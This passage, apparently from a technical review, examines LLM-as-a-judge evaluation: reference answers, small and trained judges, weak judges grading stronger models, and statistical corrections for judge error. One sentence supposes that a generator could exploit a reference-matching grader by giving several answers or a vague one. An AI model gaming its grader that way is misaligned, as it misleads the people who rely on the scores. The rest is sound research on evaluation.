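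They measured agreement with Scott's pi. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, except that chance agreement comes from the average of the two graders' shares:

$$p_e = \sum_k \left(\frac{a_k + b_k}{2}\right)^2.$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of answers to which the two graders give label $k$.

| Grader | Size | Reference shown | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | yes | 0.97 |
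| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | yes | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | no | 0.72 |

Qwen2.5-7B was right about half the time, so chance agreement is about 0.5. A pi of 0.72 therefore means that about 86% of the verdicts were right, and a pi of 0.97 means about 98.5%. The large model without the reference made about nine times as many mistakes as a model with 1/400 as many parameters that had the reference. When both models had the reference, size made almost no difference to accuracy.

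The reference helps because the judge only has to check whether an answer matches it. If the reference answer to a probability problem is 3/8 and a student writes 0.375, the judge just needs to recognise that the two are equal.

On MATH a program can do this, so a language model isn't needed. A more useful test has answers that are phrases or sentences. Chandak and colleagues took questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removed the options and had four frontier models answer in their own words. Two people graded the answers. Qwen3-4B, given the reference answer and judging without reasoning, agreed with the human graders nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Larger models without the reference answer did worse. More than 80% of the mistakes that DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made without it came from accepting wrong answers.

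This comparison somewhat favours the judges that had the reference, because the program that graded the MATH answers used it too, as did the human graders, who couldn't have solved many of the questions themselves. If a reference is wrong, a judge that copies its mistake is marked right and one that catches the mistake is marked wrong. But about one MATH reference in eight would have to be wrong to explain the whole gap between 86% and 98.5%, which seems unlikely.

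Small models learned to do this only recently. Llama 2 7B, from 2023, was a poor matcher, and Chandak and colleagues say that the method would have been much less convincing two years earlier. (Decision models also improve greatly with a reference.)

### When a reference doesn't help

Matching relies on every correct answer agreeing with the reference. Suppose a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, and the reference is a triangle. A square is also correct, but it doesn't match. Even deciding whether two large graphs are the same apart from their labels can be hard, while you can find a cycle just by following the edges. Chandak and colleagues call this matching problem NP-hard, but it isn't known to be. They also exclude translation, summarising, proofs and most programming, where good answers can differ widely.

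Many multiple-choice exam questions have more than one right answer once the options are removed. For example, "Which of these is a cause of inflation?" has one right answer on a list of four but many without the list. Filtering out questions that weren't specific enough or didn't have a single answer removed more than half of the data, and most of the remaining questions were in science and technical subjects.

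A generator could also exploit the matcher by giving several answers or a vague one, which Chandak and colleagues didn't test. Long answers can be hard to grade even when the generator isn't trying to exploit the matcher. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes grading against references with a BERT-type model, which classifies text rather than writing it. An LLM grader in that study agreed with people on 97.5% of 3,212 answers, but some disagreements came from long answers with several valid intermediate results.

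Poor references cause a different kind of error. Suppose a share $r$ of the references is correct, and the judge matches perfectly. If a share $c$ of the wrong answers to the other questions repeats the reference's mistake, then

$$\text{TPR} = r, \qquad \text{TNR} = 1 - c\,(1 - r),$$

provided that the references are equally reliable for correct and wrong answers. With $r = 0.8$ and $c = 0.5$, the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. Judges without a reference tend to accept too much, but this one mainly rejects too much. If the same model wrote the references and the answers, $c$ will probably be higher, because the same mistakes will appear in both.

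*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of the reference can matter more than the strength of the judge. Qwen2.5-7B with better references agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4o did with references written by a model. Writing its own reference may help a judge use its knowledge, but can't supply a fact it lacks. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that judges shown their own earlier answers became less accurate on the questions they had got wrong.

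### Showing the judge the source

When work has no single correct version, the most useful thing to show a judge may be the material the work was based on. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this with three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. In one case, an assistant said that its retrieved passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a cost of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot.

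On LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether statements agree with their sources, giving the three judges the source raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. In a separate test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many of the errors as it did with the full text.

For news summaries, giving judges a correct reference summary did not make up for leaving out the source article. Their balanced accuracy was 0.552 with only the reference, slightly worse than the 0.565 they had with neither the reference nor the article. Adding the reference to the article erased 82% of the gain in precision that the article had provided, so more of the judges' complaints were mistaken. This is probably because two good summaries include different facts, and the judge treats the differences as errors.

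When the judge has the source text, it may not need to be an LLM. Kumar and colleagues also tried a small entailment model, which only decides whether one statement follows from another. It found 92.7% of the errors in grounded text, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries, where the wording differs more from the source, its balanced accuracy was only 0.522, barely better than guessing.

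### Sixteen small judges with the answer key

*SLMJury* tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, and each judge gave 64,824 verdicts in each setting. The best judge, the 14B model Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. *SLMJury* concludes that reliable automated evaluation doesn't require large proprietary models.

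All 16 judges saw the answer key, and on the mathematics problems they saw a full worked solution. The result therefore concerns matching answers to a reference, and provides little evidence about whether small models can judge without one. The study also included no proprietary judges for comparison.

An accuracy of 89.55% is only slightly better than a judge could get on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, by accepting every answer. The two models answered 95.45% and 82.49% of the GSM8K questions correctly, so that judge would have been right 89% of the time. The best judges scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text.

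| Judge | Size | 10 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | – | 88.8% |

(The dash marks a model that always reasons and so can't answer in ten tokens.)

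Size mattered most among the smallest models. With ten tokens, moving from 0.6B to 1.7B in the Qwen3 family raised accuracy by 16 points, but moving from 4B to 14B raised it by only two. The type of question could matter more than size. Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.9% on mathematics but 58.7% on common-sense questions, while Phi-4 and the larger Qwen3 models had gaps of about 10 points.

The best panel of three judges scored 89.61% by voting, only 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone, because the top judges tended to make the same mistakes. Judges did slightly worse when they debated their verdicts.

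### Reasoning helps some verdicts and hurts others

Of the 13 judges that could answer either with reasoning or in ten tokens, 8 did better on mathematics with the ten-token answer, and 8 did better on common-sense questions with reasoning. The biggest change was on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

Subramanian found that reasoning greatly improved a 4B judge on JudgeBench, which seems to conflict with the mathematics result. But those judges had no reference answer and had to work out which answer was right. When the prompt includes the reference answer, most of that work is already done, and reasoning mainly gives the judge more chances to make mistakes.

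The instructions may also explain part of the difference. The ten-token prompt told judges to look only at the final answer, which was all the grading program checked. A judge that reasoned through a solution might reject a right answer because of a faulty step, and the program would count that as a mistake. The WinoGrande result is harder to explain, since a judge that has the key doesn't need to resolve the pronoun. Perhaps the judges had trouble matching the answer's wording to the option named in the key.

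Reasoning also made some judges easier to sway. An instruction to be strict lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 88.2% to 86.9% with ten tokens, but from 87.6% to 75.7% with reasoning. Qwen3-14B hardly changed under any of six such instructions in either setting.

### Correctness and quality give different rankings

The same 16 models also scored the quality of news summaries from SummEval and conversations from MT-Bench. This table shows five of the models, with rank correlations for the scoring tasks.

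| Judge | Rank on correctness | SummEval, against people | MT-Bench, against larger models | Rank on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 | 0.520 | 0.215 | 9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 0.487 | 0.550 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 0.453 | 0.466 | 4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 4 | 0.489 | 0.500 | 3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 5 | 0.479 | 0.570 | 1 |

Phi-4 fell from first place to ninth on MT-Bench, while Phi-4-Reasoning rose from fifth to first. *SLMJury* takes this as evidence that judging correctness and scoring quality rely on different capabilities, and that reasoning helps with scoring quality.

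The evidence for this is fairly weak. On SummEval, the only one of the two with human ratings, Phi-4 stayed in first place, and across all 16 judges, accuracy on correctness correlated at 0.84 with agreement with people. The MT-Bench figures measure agreement with scores from GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B. Both can reason, so a judge that reasons may score more like them without judging conversations better. MT-Bench also has only 80 questions. It would still be unwise to choose a judge for open-ended work by its accuracy with an answer key, but this experiment doesn't show that the best judge with an answer key will be poor at judging open-ended work.

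### Matching longer answers takes a larger model

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with human graders on 1,994 answers from systems that look up documents before replying. Three people graded each answer as right, partly right or wrong. Both the models and the people saw the question, the answer and a reference answer.

The first requirement for a judge was a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 models met. Han and colleagues then calculated each judge's average kappa with the three people and compared it with the people's agreement with one another:

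$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}.$$

Twenty-seven judges reached the top tier, which required a $z$ above −1. The smallest open model among them was the 12B Mistral NeMo.

| Judge | Size | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.626 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.730 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 0.798 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405B | 0.790 |
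| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 0.749 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B, about 3B active | 0.780 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 0.728 |
| GPT-5-chat | undisclosed | 0.720 |
| Another person | – | 0.801 |

Han and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size. This holds in the upper part of the table, where the 405B Llama did no better than the 70B one and Qwen3-4B beat GPT-5-chat. But the 1B and 3B Llamas did far worse than the larger ones, and no open model below 12B reached the top tier.

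The border of that tier isn't very meaningful, because the denominator, $\sigma_{\text{human}}$, is the spread of just three kappas, one for each pair of people. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral-8x7B failed with 0.754. For practical purposes, Qwen3-4B is about as good as both.

Four judges agreed with people more than people agreed with one another, by more than one standard deviation. Han and colleagues call these judges "super-consistent" and wonder whether they are more reliable than people or whether they miss subtleties. A simpler explanation is that siding with the majority raises a judge's agreement with people. Zheng and colleagues made this point about their own human baseline.

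Small models did worse here than in Chandak and colleagues' experiment, although the judge had a reference answer in both experiments. Here an answer could be partly right, so the judge had to decide how much of the reference it covered and whether what it left out mattered, which isn't necessary when comparing two numbers.

### Training a judge for one kind of verdict

There is no reference answer for which of two new research papers will be more influential, but citation counts can provide one for older papers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) used those counts to train small judges for this task. Each judge received the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers from the same field and period, and had to pick the one with more citations. The training data contained 720,341 pairs.

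During training, a model writes several reasoned verdicts on the same pair. Each verdict gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes a verdict more or less likely according to

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight verdicts are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model receives no example explanations to copy, so it has to find reasoning that leads to the right verdict.

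The test had 1,000 pairs. As on JudgeBench, a judge had to be right in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Before training | After training | After training, on 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3% | 61.9% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 76.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.2% | 79.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 81.5% | 73.9% |
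| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7% | – | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.4% | – | – |
| MiniMax-M3 | 78.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.6% | – | – |

(The last four are larger general models that reasoned before answering and had no special training for the task.)

After training, the 3B judge beat the untrained 32B model by nine points, and Qwen3-4B beat DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.1. The trained 30B judge scored highest, but its 1.1-point lead over GPT-5.4 is small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, with 87.5% against 83.5%.

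Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 5.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must usually have contradicted itself when the order of the responses changed or failed to give a usable verdict. Part of the improvement in the smallest models came from fixing this basic fault. Larger models still did better after training, though each increase in size helped less than the one before.

The two Qwen3 judges still improved by 8 to 12 points on pairs matched by author and institution or by topic, so they learned more than which authors are famous or which subjects are fashionable. Without further training, the 30B judge also picked the paper with the better peer-review scores 88.5% of the time. But citations measure attention as well as quality, so a judge trained on them may undervalue good work on an unpopular subject.

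Tong and colleagues also used the trained 4B judge to teach a 30B model to propose research ideas. A panel of three larger models preferred the trained 30B model's ideas to those of the original 81.5% of the time. With the untrained 4B model as the judge, the figure was still 73.0%. Nobody carried out the ideas, so these results measure only the panel's preferences.

### How trained judges age

A trained judge can do worse on papers newer than its training data. The Qwen2.5 judges from 3B upwards lost about seven or eight points on such papers, all from 2025. The two Qwen3 judges had the same training data but lost nothing, perhaps because the underlying models are newer and contain more information about subjects that were current in 2025.

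New generators may also cause problems. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on olympiad-style mathematics problems, using nine generators split into an older, weaker group that solved about 25% of the problems on a single attempt and a newer, stronger group that solved about 45%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same generator, and the judges saw no reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the example judgments for training.

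The table shows the judges' accuracy on the newer generators' answers to questions that weren't in the training data. A judgment counted as correct only if the judge was right with the answers in both orders. The judges were trained with both SFT and DPO.

| Judge | Untrained | Trained on older answers | Trained on newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
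| Mistral-24B | 38.0% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Judges trained on older answers scored 4.0 to 7.6 points lower than judges trained on up-to-date ones, but they still had 76% to 87% of the improvement that up-to-date training gave.

Singh and colleagues also point out that every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer answers than on older ones. This is weaker evidence of ageing, because the untrained models also did worse on the newer answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The newer generators' mistakes may be harder to spot.

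Judges trained on newer answers lost little accuracy on the older generators' answers, scoring between 2.9 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on older ones. Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers was less effective than training a new judge on those answers alone. With DPO alone, continued training raised Mistral-24B's accuracy on newer answers from 65.4% to 66.1%, while a judge trained only on newer answers scored 69.7%.

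New questions were at least as much of a problem as new generators. Judges trained and tested on newer answers were 5.9 to 10.2 points less accurate on new questions than on fresh answers to questions from the training data. Mistral-24B had the biggest drop, from 81.3% to 71.1%. Testing a trained judge on questions from its training data will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new ones, even if the generator stays the same.

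## When the judge is weaker than the model it judges

A small judge can grade work from a much stronger model if it has a reference answer. Otherwise, it has to rely on its own ability, and the newest generators may be better than any judge available.

A judge can be weaker than a generator in three ways. It may have fewer parameters, it may solve fewer problems overall, or it may be less likely to solve the particular problem in front of it. These don't always go together. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, yet as a judge of mathematics it caught only 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. And a judge that solves 60% of a test may solve nearly all of the geometry and almost none of the number theory, so its overall score won't show whether it can check a given proof. (Reasoning before the verdict can also make up for some missing parameters.)

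### Strong generators make mistakes that are harder to see

The figure for Qwen2.5-72B comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters judged one another's solutions. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 exam questions from MMLU-Pro and 901 problems on reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. Each judge then saw eight of each model's solutions to a problem, four right and four wrong where possible. It judged them one at a time without a reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

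The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all the models on it. Judges accepted correct solutions more often on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues explain this using what the judges wrote. The judges tend to compare a solution with their own answer, which is more often wrong on hard problems. On those problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own answer. Such mistakes are therefore an important cause, but most of the wrongful rejections must have another cause or contain mistakes that the model checking them missed.

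Judges accepted most correct solutions from weak and strong generators alike, but they missed far more of the strong generators' mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

Weak generators often contradict themselves or make mistakes in simple arithmetic, and a judge can spot these errors without solving the problem. A stronger generator might overlook one case early on and then reason correctly from there, so nothing in the solution looks wrong. This fits the result in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, where judges did much worse when a different model wrote the flawed answers.

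Wrong labels may account for part of the drop. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a correct solution counts as a mistake, and a judge that accepts it counts as fooled. Such cases make up a bigger share of a strong generator's apparent mistakes because it makes fewer real ones. But to explain the whole drop from 68% to 17%, about three quarters of Qwen3-32B's apparent mistakes would have to be correct solutions, which seems very unlikely.

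These models are now old, so the exact rates are out of date. But the researchers also found strong generators' mistakes harder to detect when they tried reasoning models and the much larger Qwen3-235B. High scores on JudgeBench don't show that the problem has gone away, because GPT-4o wrote the answers in its main set, and the 2026 judges that score above 90% there are much stronger than GPT-4o.

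### When a better judge helps

Across all problems, models that solved more were also better judges. The relationship looked different at each level of difficulty:

| Problems | Average success rate | Effect of the judge's own ability on its balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | little; accuracy levels off near 65% in mathematics and is flat elsewhere |
| Medium | 40–50% | steady improvement, with a correlation above 0.9 |
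| Easy | 80–90% | steady improvement, then a sharp rise once the judge solves about 90% |

On hard problems in ordinary-language reasoning, the judges did worse than guessing.

Zhou and colleagues also measured what a judge is worth as a filter, by discarding the solutions it rejected and checking how many of the rest were correct. If a generator is right with probability $\theta$, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

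$$\frac{\theta \cdot \text{TPR}}{\theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{TNR})}.$$

Suppose one generator is right 60% of the time and another 80%, and the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions from either. If the judge rejects 68% of the weaker generator's mistakes but only 17% of the stronger one's, about 81% of the accepted solutions are correct for both generators, despite the 20-point difference before filtering.

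Filtering by GPT-4o cut Gemma 2 27B's lead over Gemma 2 9B from 10.3 points to 2.5 on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Across whole datasets, filtering typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak generator and a strong one.

Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge made little difference on very easy problems, on very hard ones or with strong generators, but neither judge helped much in those cases. Filtering gained about 10 points at best. A developer who finds that a cheap judge matches an expensive one should check that both are better than no judge at all.

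### A better generator can get a lower score

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 70 right, and grades two generators against its own answers. Generator A gets the same 70 right plus 10 more, and generator B gets the same 70 right plus 20 more. The generators make mistakes only on questions the judge also got wrong, and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the judge marks those mistakes as correct. A scores 90 (70 correct answers plus 20 mistakes) and B scores 80 (70 plus 10). The judge ranks the better generator second because it marks a correct answer as an error wherever its own answer is wrong.

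Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens on two-option questions if the generators correctly answer every question the judge does. Real models don't fully meet this condition, but when the researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, an exam-style test, the ranking of the ten best models changed a great deal, even though 79% of the key was correct.

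A judge can have high agreement with people and still rank two generators in the wrong order. A judge that agrees with the true labels 85% of the time could score one generator 15 points too high and the other 15 points too low. Without further assumptions, its ranking is certain to be right only if the generators' true scores differ by more than 30 points.

### Correcting for known error rates

A flawed judge can still measure a stronger generator if we know how often it makes each kind of mistake. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, or 1 − TNR. Collot and colleagues' formula gives the share of answers that a judge will accept, $p$, from its error rates and the generator's true pass rate, $\theta$. Solving it for $\theta$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

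$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose we know that a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If it accepts 70% of a generator's answers, the true share of correct answers is (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which can show how common a disease is even though they misdiagnose some people.

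The correction doesn't improve any single verdict. In the example, only 77% of the accepted answers are correct, and we can't tell from the formula which ones.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and points out that the raw score can be too high or too low. This judge would correctly score a generator whose true pass rate is 80%, but it would overrate any weaker generator and underrate any stronger one. A generator that is right 95% of the time would score only 87.5%, so a weak judge may hide real progress among the strongest models.

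In practice, the two rates are estimates from answers that people have labelled. With $n$ judge verdicts, $m_1$ labelled correct answers and $m_0$ labelled wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

Judge verdicts are easy to collect, so $n$ can be large enough to make the first term negligible. With 100 labelled answers of each kind, the estimate in the example is 60%, plus or minus about 10 points. If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the generator and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points. The correction therefore saves labels only if the same labels can be reused for several generators.

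When the judge is weak, the denominator, TPR − FPR, can be very small. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions, so even if it accepted every correct one, TPR − FPR would be only 0.17. Dividing by 0.17 makes any error in the numerator about six times as large.

### When the error rates change with the generator

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid for a new set of answers if the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. One set of labels could then be used for every generator. But the verdicts in *Variation in Verification* clearly depended on which generator wrote the answer.

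Suppose the rates of 0.90 and 0.40 were measured on an older generator, and that it and a newer one are both right 60% of the time. The newer one's mistakes are subtler, and the judge accepts 60% of them. The judge passes 78% of the new generator's answers, which the correction changes to 76%. The new generator scores 8 points higher than the old one before the correction and 16 points higher after it, although the two are equally accurate.

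If the true rates exceed the assumed ones by $e_{\text{TPR}}$ and $e_{\text{FPR}}$, the corrected score is too high by

$$\frac{\theta\, e_{\text{TPR}} + (1-\theta)\, e_{\text{FPR}}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}},$$

with the assumed rates in the denominator. More verdicts don't reduce this error. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, prove a similar result for a method that fixes the judge's error rates in advance and also uses human labels. If the assumed rates are slightly wrong and both kinds of data grow together, the random error vanishes but the bias remains. The estimate becomes more and more certain of the wrong number.

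For a strong generator, the judge's true positive rate matters most. If the generator is right 95% of the time, an error in the true positive rate changes the corrected score 19 times as much as an equal error in the false positive rate. (Shen and colleagues call a flagged failure a "positive", so in their terms the false positive rate matters most when failures are rare.) If the true positive rate falls from the assumed 0.90 to 0.85, the corrected score drops by 9.5 points. Since judges reject more correct answers on harder problems, correcting scores on a hard test with rates measured on an easy one could make a strong generator look much worse than it is.

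*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how far apart the rates can be in practice. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B to MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives TPR − FPR (Youden's J), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

| Subject | Judge | On Gemma 3 12B | On Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
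| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 |

Both judges were much worse at judging Gemma's biology answers. Gemma 4 might have favoured answers from a related model, but that can't explain why Mistral Large did worse on them too. When Fiedler corrected the biology comparison using the same error rates for both generators, the result favoured the wrong generator with high confidence. In simulations, a large enough difference between a judge's error rates on the two generators made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw verdicts.

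Fiedler recommends estimating TPR − FPR separately for each generator before sharing any labels. If two generators' values clearly differ, they need separate corrections. Finding no clear difference doesn't show that they can share one, because a small sample may miss a real difference.

Separate corrections can also fail for lack of labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether products and films recommended by language models exist in a catalogue. The judge's error rate was 2.3% on one dataset and 21.8% on another. On the first dataset, one of the two rates used in the correction was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected scores came out below zero. The same problem arises with a strong generator. If it is right 97% of the time, 200 random answers will contain only about six mistakes from which to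 estimate the judge's false positive rate.

### The judge can at best halve the human labels

If people have to label each new generator's answers anyway, they could simply average those labels. The judge can make that average more precise. Let $\bar{s}_n$ be the average human label on $n$ random answers, $\bar{j}_n$ the judge's average on the same answers, and $\bar{j}_N$ its average on a much larger set. A combined estimate is

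$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{s}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{j}_N - \bar{j}_n).$$

Prediction-powered inference compares the judge's acceptance rates on the labelled sample and the large set. If the rate is lower on the sample, the sample probably has slightly fewer good answers than is typical, so the method raises the estimate. The judge's general leniency cancels out because it affects both rates.

When $N$ is very large, the variance is $\text{Var}(s - \lambda j)/n$. The best choice is $\lambda = \text{Cov}(s,j)/\text{Var}(j)$, which gives

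$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{n}\,(1 - \rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. So $n$ labels are worth as much as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels without the judge. In the example with a true pass rate of 60%, $\rho^2$ is about 0.29, so 200 labels do the work of 280 and the margin shrinks from about 7 points to about 6. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data.

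They then show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the generator. Let $w$ be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong, $u$ the share that the judge rejects, and $a$ the share that are both wrong and rejected. The judge misses $w - a$ and wrongly rejects $u - a$, so the assumption is

$$(w - a) + (u - a) \ge w, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad a \le \frac{u}{2}.$$

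In other words, at least half of the answers that the judge rejects are correct. The squared correlation can be written as

$$\rho^2 = \frac{a/u - w}{1 - w} \cdot \frac{a/w - u}{1 - u}.$$

If the judge is better than nothing, both fractions are positive. The first is at most ½ because $a/u$ is at most ½, and the second is at most 1 because $a/w$ is at most 1. Then $\rho^2 \le ½$ and $1/(1-\rho^2) \le 2$, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

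Even this saving requires a judge with the right kind of errors. These three judges all agree with the true labels 90% of the time, on a generator that is right 90% of the time:

| The judge rejects | $\rho^2$ | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| all wrong answers and 11% of correct ones | 0.44 | 556 |
| 45% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones | 0.18 | 824 |
| nothing | 0 | 1,000 |

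The limit depends on several assumptions. People label a random sample of the generator's answers, each label and verdict is either "right" or "wrong", and the estimate is unbiased. Nothing is known in advance about the judge's errors on this generator. Most importantly, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the generator.

That last assumption is reasonable when judging is about as hard as answering. The limit is looser when judging is much easier, or when a reference answer makes it easier. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the generator could in principle cut the number of labels needed to a quarter.

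Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helps a little, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar factor-of-two limit for prediction-powered inference in that case. Choosing more carefully which answers to label might also help, though in their tests the gain rarely exceeded a factor of two at the frontier.

In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, savings were below the limit in nearly all cases, and often far below it on MMLU. With yes-or-no verdicts, the only exception was when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU, judging meant comparing a generator's answer with the judge's own, so we can learn little from these results about judges that look for faults in the reasoning.

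Accepting a small bias is another way around the limit. Shen and colleagues estimate the pass rate and the judge's two error rates together, but restrict the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the usual methods, or by up to about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. But in their main tests the judge was much larger than the generator, such as Llama 3.3 70B judging Alpaca 7B, so the method's value for judging frontier models is unclear.

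### Training an 8B model with a 1.7B judge

A weak judge may be good enough to supply rewards for training, because training doesn't require an exact pass rate. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B alternately to answer questions and to write a short rubric for each question. A smaller frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored the answers against the rubric, and those scores were the reward for answering. The reward for writing rubrics depended mainly on how much higher the judge scored the better of two answers. No person chose the better answer, which the researchers usually took to be the one from later in training.

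They then repeated the training with judges of other sizes. In the table, rubric accuracy is how well the judge and the trained rubrics together picked the best answers on RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench. The last two columns give the trained 8B model's average score on 12 tests and its average without the two coding tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | Rubric accuracy | 8B model, all 12 tests | 8B model, without coding |
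|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1% | 67.9% | 66.7% |
| 1.7B | 46.0% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| 4B | 61.6% | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| 8B | 59.5% | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| 14B | 67.6% | 69.0% | 67.6% |
| 32B | 66.5% | 67.7% | 67.9% |

Larger judges were generally more accurate, but the 1.7B judge produced the best 8B model. Li and colleagues conclude that the rubric's content matters more than the judge's ability. They suggest that a large judge can interpret a vague criterion, so the rubric writer has less reason to be precise.

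Training made the rubrics more precise. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model's rubric checked whether the answer "correctly calculates the maximum area", while the trained rubric gave 80% of the weight to whether the answer was 144. Across 100 questions, the share of criteria that named a specific value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%, and the share that were bare labels such as "Flow and Coherence" fell from 21.9% to 0.3%.

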